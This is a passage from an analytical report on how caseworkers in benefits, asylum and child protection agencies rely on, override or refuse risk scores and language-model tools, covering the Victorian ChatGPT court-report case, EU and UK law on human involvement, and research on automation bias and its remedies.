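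Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied how far these counsellors took ownership of the decision or detached themselves from it. They conclude that the promised benefits of these tools, such as equal treatment, are complicated to achieve in a real agency. Detachment also makes records harder to interpret, because a counsellor who feels no ownership of a decision may disagree with a rating and apply it anyway. A low rate of changed ratings therefore wouldn't prove that staff accepted the tool.

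Staff in Flanders, Belgium, have used risk scores mainly to decide which jobseekers to contact first. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared assignment to counselling there by algorithm, by the jobseekers themselves and by counsellors. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of people, and counsellors seemed to have valuable private information. If so, it is sensible to let counsellors depart from the scores.

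Arni and Körtner (2026) ran a field experiment in which caseworkers in public employment agencies saw a prediction of how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. The aim was to shift their effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs, but they put more effort into people with short predicted spells, who then left unemployment even faster.

Anyone who measured only whether the predictions changed caseworkers' beliefs would have reported successful reliance. The pattern fits Lipsky's account of officials who favour promising cases. Caseworkers could have believed that their help did more good in those cases, so the pattern may not be deliberate resistance. But more accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem, and might make it worse by helping caseworkers find the easiest cases.

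Caseworkers could also defend such choices. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) points out that a prediction of long-term unemployment does not estimate how much a programme would help. Sweden's employment service recommends programmes to people at highest risk, while policymakers want both to raise overall employment and to prioritise those in greatest need. If a course would help someone at medium risk more than someone at high risk, a caseworker has to choose between these aims.

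Austria's proposed algorithm lowered the predicted chance of finding work for people with care duties, but only if they were women. This prediction could be accurate if employers treat mothers worse than fathers. If the agency then gave less support to people with poor prospects, these women would lose help because of the disadvantage that made them need it. A counsellor could accept that the prediction was accurate and still reasonably refuse to apply the category.

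That counsellor might instead leave the care duties off the form. The software would then produce a better category, the counsellor would follow it, and the records would show that the counsellor agreed with the software. Allegheny County told its screeners little about how their score worked because it feared this kind of adjustment.

An official who changes the inputs may help one client, but leaves false data in the system and hides their objection from managers who could change the rule. With a chatbot, an official can get a similar result by rewording the question until the reply suits them. This rewording is even harder to detect because it puts no false entry in the client's file.

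### Refusing one use of a language model

Officials can accept a language model for some tasks and refuse it for others, because it has many uses where a risk score has one. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes a dispute over translation. Several cities in northern California tested handheld devices that caption public meetings live in almost 50 languages. A clerk in San Jose said that the devices cut costs and extended access beyond the three languages the city had previously supported. Officials in San Francisco declined to use such tools because of their mistakes. The software converts speech to text and then translates the text, so errors can build up.

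San Francisco's objection would presumably weaken if the translations became accurate enough, so it is a disagreement about evidence rather than resistance in the strict sense. Refusal also has a drawback, because someone who speaks a language for which a city has no interpreter may prefer a flawed translation to none.

The case for refusing to use the software is stronger in a benefit interview. Shorey notes that the difference between "fired" and "laid off" can affect an unemployment claim. A caseworker who doesn't speak the claimant's language can't tell if the software's translation confuses the two, so telling staff to check the output offers little protection. They could sensibly use the software to draft an English letter, because they can read the draft.

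Much non-use of language models has nothing to do with principle, as the declining use of Nava's chatbot showed.

Professional bodies give workers another reason to refuse some uses. NASW's *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (2026) tells American social workers that they have a duty to comply with emerging ethical standards. This duty could support a worker who refuses to let a chatbot assess a client, but it could also count against one who enters that client's details into a public chatbot. Unions give workers a way to bargain over a tool instead of ignoring it, and Shorey reports that 32% of US public administrators belong to one.

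### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The case involved a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court was relying on the report to decide whether the child needed protection. One passage recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage described the same doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided, and presented it as a strength.

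The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a department lawyer read it on the day of a hearing and noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the mistakes had not changed any decision about the child.

The worker said ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs. They said they had checked the text and removed identifying details. But OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other personal information, which OpenAI then held outside the department's control.

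Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, perhaps longer, and had watched demonstrations. The department had general policies on technology and privacy, but OVIC found that it had no specific rules on chatbots at the time, so the worker had not defied a clear ban.

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling, unusually polished language and overly positive descriptions of parents. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and sometimes disagreed, so the true number could be lower than 100. It could also be higher, because a carefully edited draft might leave no signs. None of the other suspected uses appeared to affect a risk assessment as seriously as the one in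 the original report.

Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, according to computer logs, which did not record what the employees typed. When the chief information officer emailed these employees to ask how they used such tools, ten replied.

The department accepted it had breached two privacy principles, but called the case an isolated incident and said use of generative AI was "not prolific". The claim about use is hard to accept given the logs, although many of the visits may have been harmless. The ten employees described uses that included translation, study and help with an Outlook macro.

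In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools for work. The department also had to block a list of such tools and prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. It had to keep the blocks in place from November 2024 until 5 November 2026 and report to OVIC every six months. A block on office computers can't stop staff from typing the same notes into a tool on their own phones, where the department has no logs.

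Wider rules apply to the whole Victorian public sector. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells agencies to keep personal information out of public chatbots. A revision in June 2026 clarified that staff should not use these chatbots for decisions or assessments that may have consequences for people. Separate guidance covers tools that agencies buy and run securely.

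In an invented example in the rules, an employee has a chatbot write a parole assessment, and a supervisor spots the flawed reasoning and rewrites it. In the real case, the manager had approved the report, and only a later reader caught the error.

### How many staff use unapproved tools

Shorey compares two American surveys. In October 2023, mayors' answers suggested that only 2% of cities were using AI. In September 2024, more than half of senior government workers said they regularly used AI applications. Shorey sees signs of rapid growth in AI use and of a gap between what agencies have approved and what individuals do.

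The two figures can't measure that gap, because the surveys were nearly a year apart and asked different people about different things. The second covered federal, state and local workers, and some respondents may have been using approved tools. Both surveys are old, and use has probably grown since.

Asking staff directly may not produce a reliable answer either. Victoria's department knew exactly which employees had visited the site, and almost all of them ignored its question. Logs don't capture use on personal phones, and document reviews don't catch AI-generated text that staff have edited well. To get an accurate estimate, an agency would probably need an anonymous survey that separates approved tools from public ones and asks whether staff enter details about clients.

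### Opposition from outside the office

Public opposition can change officials' work even if none of them resists the tool. Oregon dropped its child welfare screening score in 2022, and screeners there then had to make decisions without it.

In New York, families and their advocates object to the algorithms that the city's child protection agency has used since 2018. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a strongly critical article, reports that the original score draws on 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and earlier contact with the agency, even contact that led to no finding of abuse. The agency replies that the algorithms only prioritise cases for staff to review. According to Defector, the city's yearly disclosures don't explain in detail how caseworkers use the results. Families therefore can't tell whether their objections have changed how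 caseworkers use the scores.

### Whether agencies should require use

Agencies have a reasonable case for requiring staff to use a tool. A tool can't help if workers ignore it, and the Colorado trial suggests that children suffered less harm when teams could see a score. Required use might also make a family's treatment depend less on which worker handles the case. It would make evaluation easier too, because a tool that half the staff ignore can look useless even if it helps those who use it.

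Workers can reply that the agency gets the benefits while they take the blame. Shorey cites the scholar Ben Green's argument that policies relying on human oversight shift responsibility for a technology onto workers and away from the companies that make it and the institutions that adopt it. Shorey also cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. Staff who must use a tool and check its output may stop checking if their deadlines stay the same.

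Both sides have a point, but requiring staff to look at a score is easier to defend than requiring them to follow it. Even the first requirement may be unnecessary, since Colorado's teams usually looked at the score without one. Managers can't easily make staff think about the score, and pressuring them to agree with a tool gives them a reason to adjust its inputs.

The case for required use is weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about rules, because wrong suggestions did harm on easy questions in the SNAP experiment. An agency should forbid staff from entering a client's details into a public chatbot, but it also has to deal with the workload that made the chatbot attractive.

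## What makes human oversight real

Agencies usually promise that a person will review what a decision aid produces, whether or not they require staff to use it. Software makes mistakes and doesn't have all the information about a case, but an official can catch the mistakes, add what is missing and explain the decision to the person it affects. On this view, an agency can safely use imperfect software as long as an official has the final say.

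Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an ability people have rarely shown. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and usually make worse decisions when they do.

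Green also argues that promising human review makes it easier to adopt bad tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to influence a sentence at all.

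### How far the objection goes

A reviewer can improve decisions without catching every error. Suppose an aid is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer catches 30% of its 15 errors. That adds 4.5 correct decisions. Each correct recommendation she rejects subtracts one, so she improves on the aid only if she rejects fewer than about 5% of them (4.5 / 85). If the aid is right in 99 of 100 cases and she still catches 30% of errors, the limit falls to 0.3%. Reviewers can therefore make decisions worse, as Green argues, but an agency can measure whether its own reviewers do.

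Some officials seem to meet this standard. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. The later Colorado trial weakens Green's conclusion that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm it wouldn't trust without frequent overrides. Colorado's score left out the allegation, so officials could not sensibly decide by the score alone, but it seems to have helped teams that had heard the allegation.

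Another reply is that, besides catching errors, reviewers can listen to a claimant and weigh things that no score measures. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgment, but cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. An official with the final say may therefore still decide on narrower grounds than the law requires.

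Green does not want to leave decisions to software, and considers it an open question how much better design could improve oversight. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency publish a written case for it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then win public approval. The public may be no better than caseworkers at judging algorithms, but it would at least have test results to consider and no queue of claims to clear. Green's objection is convincing when rules merely require a reviewer, but much weaker when an agency has tested its reviewers under working conditions.

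### What counts as human involvement in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Read literally, it does not apply if an official plays any part in the decision, which gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a benefit score that caseworkers nearly always follow, although the case concerned a private company that supplied scores to others.

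In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a new test. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The Act also lets software make more decisions alone, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion and political opinions. Asylum claims often contain this kind of data.

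A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, train staff to use it, keep it under human oversight and offer a route of appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The memorandum does not directly bind the states and counties that handle food benefits and child protection.

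All of these tests depend on how much the software influences the official, which few agencies measure. Green describes European and British guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human role is not real. But two offices can agree with an aid equally often and rely on it very differently. A quota for overrides would be worse, because if an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases, an official who has to reject ten recommendations must reject at least five correct ones.

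*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk systems include many that help authorities decide on benefits or asylum.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, those for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment. An agency might argue that this exemption covers a summarising tool, although an omission in the summary can change the decision.

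England's newest guidance is the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department on 20 November. It is mainly for councils and has no statutory force. In August, SCIE's *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (2026) had reported that councils were working on the same problems in parallel and wanted clearer ways to share what they learned.

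### A legal opinion on the asylum tools

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) applies existing British law to the Home Office's two language model tools. Barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the legal opinion for Open Rights Group, a campaign group. They start from the rule that officials must consider every material fact in an asylum claim. If a caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out such a fact, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker ignored relevant evidence. The decision may also depend on an error of fact if the summary contains a false statement.

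The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a duty to make proper enquiries before it uses such tools, so it should have examined how accurate they are, whether they change decisions or disadvantage some groups, and whether something simpler would save as much time. They consider it "likely to be unlawful" that applicants aren't told about the AI or shown the summaries. Open Rights Group believes the opinion could help applicants challenge the decisions on their claims, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

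This is an opinion for a campaign group, based on public information, and a court might disagree. Some details are also open to question. The barristers assume that the policy search tool gives no references, although the Home Office reported in its evaluation that it does. They say they can find no clear guidance that staff should read all the source material, yet they quote a Home Office reply that decision-makers must review the full transcript. Their stronger, practical point is that they found no sign of adequate technical measures or audits to ensure that staff do this.

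The government's own AI Playbook, published in February 2025, calls for meaningful human control. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots to explain why. Both tools went into general use after the Playbook was published, although the pilots took place before it.

### Authority to reject the advice

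A reviewer needs the authority to reject advice and must be able to do so without unusual effort or risk. The AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output, and that agencies give them the authority to do so. European guidance on the GDPR has a similar requirement.

Most officials already have the formal power to reject a decision aid's advice, and Green is right that this power does not guarantee good decisions. Whether they use it depends partly on how much work a rejection takes. Allegheny's staff need a supervisor's approval to close a case under the high-risk protocol, but not to investigate it. In the experiment where online workers checked emissions figures, those who had to enter the correct figure after each rejection let more wrong figures stand.

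Many agencies require a written reason only when an official departs from the advice, which makes it easier to agree. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. A sensible trial would compare the usual rule with requiring a short reason either way. It should count both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, because making rejection easier could increase bad overrides as well as good ones.

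### Access to the evidence

An official can't check advice without seeing what it is based on. Immigration rules require asylum decision-makers to consider all the relevant facts, and Article 14 will require that overseers can interpret a system's output correctly. Neither rule guarantees that a summary will include page references.

Citations have some experimental support. In the study of court cases, people were faster and more accurate with AI findings that included citations than with no AI. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

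Explaining how an algorithm works is a less promising remedy. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which a more transparent model made errors harder to spot. An explanation may give an official more machine-written text to believe, whereas a citation points to evidence that the machine did not write.

The barristers propose using software to index transcripts instead of summarizing them, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can't soften the applicant's account, and the official has to read the original words. It could still miss a paragraph, so it would prevent distortion better than omission. It would also save less time on a straightforward case, where a short summary might be enough to refresh the official's memory.

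### Time to check

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act states how long a review should take. Suppose a summary of a 50-page asylum interview contains 30 statements and saves 23 minutes, as in the Home Office pilot, before any further checking. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check a statement with a page reference, two minutes to check one without, and one minute to read a page of the transcript. The table is also based on the assumption that an official who looks at the right passage always notices the error.

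| Check | Minutes needed | Minutes still saved | Finds one invented statement | Finds an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 | No | No |
| Five random statements, with references | 2.5 | 20.5 | One time in six | Rarely |
| All 30 statements, with references | 15 | 8 | Yes | Only on a page she opens |
| All 30 statements, without references | 60 | −37 | Yes | Perhaps |
| The whole transcript | 50 | −27 | Yes | Yes |

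Checking every statement saves time overall only if each check takes less than 46 seconds (23 minutes / 30). Page references make that possible. Without them, reading the whole transcript is quicker than searching for each statement, so the summary saves no time. The barristers similarly doubt that staff could read everything carefully and still work faster. Even if knowing the outline helps staff read faster, in this example they would have to read more than twice as fast to break even (50 / 23).

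An agency could instead have staff check one summary in ten against the full transcript. This would take an average of five minutes per case and leave 18 of the 23 minutes saved. It would show how often the tool fails, but it would not protect the nine applicants whose summaries went unchecked.

Errors also cost the agency money. The barristers cite a newspaper report that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50. One extra appeal in about 350 cases (4,000 / 11.50) would then cancel the saving, even without counting the harm to the applicant.

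Checking is easier to fit in when a tool saves more time. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a pilot in Swindon cut the average time to write up a care assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The conversation took 30 minutes, down from 90. A social worker who checked the write-up against the whole recording would still save two hours. The department does not say how much of the remaining hour and a half went on checking. If managers fill all the time saved with extra cases, none of it is left for checking.

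### Skill in spotting errors

Reviewing an algorithm can be harder than doing the original task. Green draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that organisations automate work because machines do it better, then ask people to judge whether the machines did it well. M-25-21 requires agencies to train the people who use high-impact systems. The AI Act's provision on automation bias concerns awareness, but officials who know about the bias can still have it.

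Students whom Skitka taught about automation errors made fewer errors of commission (following wrong advice) but no fewer errors of omission (missing what the system failed to flag). If officials react the same way, a warning about automation bias would help them more with a chatbot's wrong answer than with a fact missing from a summary.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants either made a first choice before seeing the advice, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

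In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the first of these ideas on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgment before seeing an AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgment first therefore seems to reduce overreliance partly by making people rely on the AI less even when it is right, although it did not slow the work. Agencies should use this method where following wrong advice is more dangerous than ignoring correct advice. It is hard to apply to an AI summary, because an official who has not read the file has no judgment to record. However, a caseworker who conducted the interview could list its main points before opening the summary.

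A confidence figure is an AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed these figures to online workers predicting people's incomes. The workers' trust matched the AI's reliability better, but their decisions were no more accurate. Reviewers who doubt an AI's answer also need some way to find a better one.

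None of the results in this table comes from benefit, asylum or child protection staff at work.

| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, delay or advice on request | 199 people choosing ingredients | Less overreliance than with explanations |
| First judgment before advice | 19 veterinary radiologists | Less agreement with both right and wrong advice |
| AI findings with citations | People reviewing court cases | Accuracy 5.3 points higher and work 24–34% faster than without AI |
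| Confidence figures | Online workers predicting incomes | Better-matched trust, no gain in accuracy |
| Disclaimers or highlighted words | 400 people using a chatbot | Less overreliance in some conditions, but generally no better at telling right advice from wrong |
| Training about automation errors | Students in a flight simulation | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but missed events did not fall |
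| A second crew member, or "Verify" on screen | Students in a flight simulation | No reduction in errors |

Team discussion has not had a fair test in an agency. Colorado's teams made better choices when they could see a score, but the trial did not compare them with individuals. In the flight simulation, a second person did not help, perhaps because two people can neglect the same gauge. Discussion is more likely to help if team members have read different parts of a file than if they have all read the same summary.

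An office could plant errors to test whether any of these remedies works there. Airport security software already adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards which were fictional. Planted errors can also serve as practice. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report the rare ones later.

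An asylum office could plant 50 errors in summaries of closed claims. If staff caught 30, their detection rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. Suppose the same staff reported 30 real errors in a month. At a 60% detection rate, there would have been about 50, so about 20 would have gone unnoticed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, so the planted ones should include omissions. Staff may also take more care in a test than on a busy afternoon. An office that hid planted errors among live cases would get a more realistic figure, but it would have to reveal each one before anyone decided the claim.

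### A record of what was done

An agency can't show that staff reviewed an aid's advice unless it keeps a record of what they saw and did. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and agencies to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because a complaint or an appeal can easily take longer.

The barristers want an audit trail that covers each step of an asylum decision. A useful one would include the question, the reply, the passages the official opened, the decision, and the version of the model. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that suppliers regularly replace models, which could change how a tool behaves without the Home Office knowing. If 30 applicants later complain about missing evidence, the Home Office would need to know whether their summaries came from the same version.

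The UK's public register of algorithmic tools describes how each listed tool should work, but only records of individual cases can show whether staff followed the process. Illingworth learned from the register about the Disclosure and Barring Service's use of summaries, but neither asylum tool appeared there when the barristers wrote their opinion.

A record may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants in a simulation answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation errors than the others. But they had reliable instruments, so they could act on the pressure to be accurate. A caseworker without page references or enough time may respond to the same pressure by writing more defensive notes. Officials can also easily satisfy a logging requirement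 without doing the work, for example by scrolling to the end of a transcript.

### Who answers for a missed error

When an aid's advice causes harm, the last person to approve it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but their superiors had chosen to give them an unreliable tool.

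In a benefits or asylum office, the worker's share of the blame can be much smaller. Suppose an AI summary of an asylum interview leaves out the applicant's statement that police had demanded to know where she was. With a target to meet and no page references, the caseworker reads the transcript quickly, misses the statement and refuses the claim. The mistake is formally the caseworker's because the rules required reading everything, but managers chose a summary without references, set the target and stopped having specialists check every summary before staff saw it.

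An agency can judge whether she had a real chance of finding the statement by giving the same summary, with the same time and tools, to a sample of her colleagues. If nine out of ten also miss it, disciplining her would not protect the next applicant, but she was probably careless if nine find it. An agency that has already planted errors would know roughly how often its staff miss them. In the experiment with draft replies to patients, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, so a doctor who missed one was doing what most colleagues did.

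Official statements differ on who is responsible. British ministers have told Parliament that caseworkers remain accountable for every child maintenance decision. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said when the social care guidance came out that "organisations must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI. Both can be true if workers answer for how they use their time, evidence and authority, and managers answer for whether these were enough. A single worker wrote the ChatGPT court report in Victoria, but the privacy regulator addressed its orders to the department, which alone could change the rules and software for everyone else.
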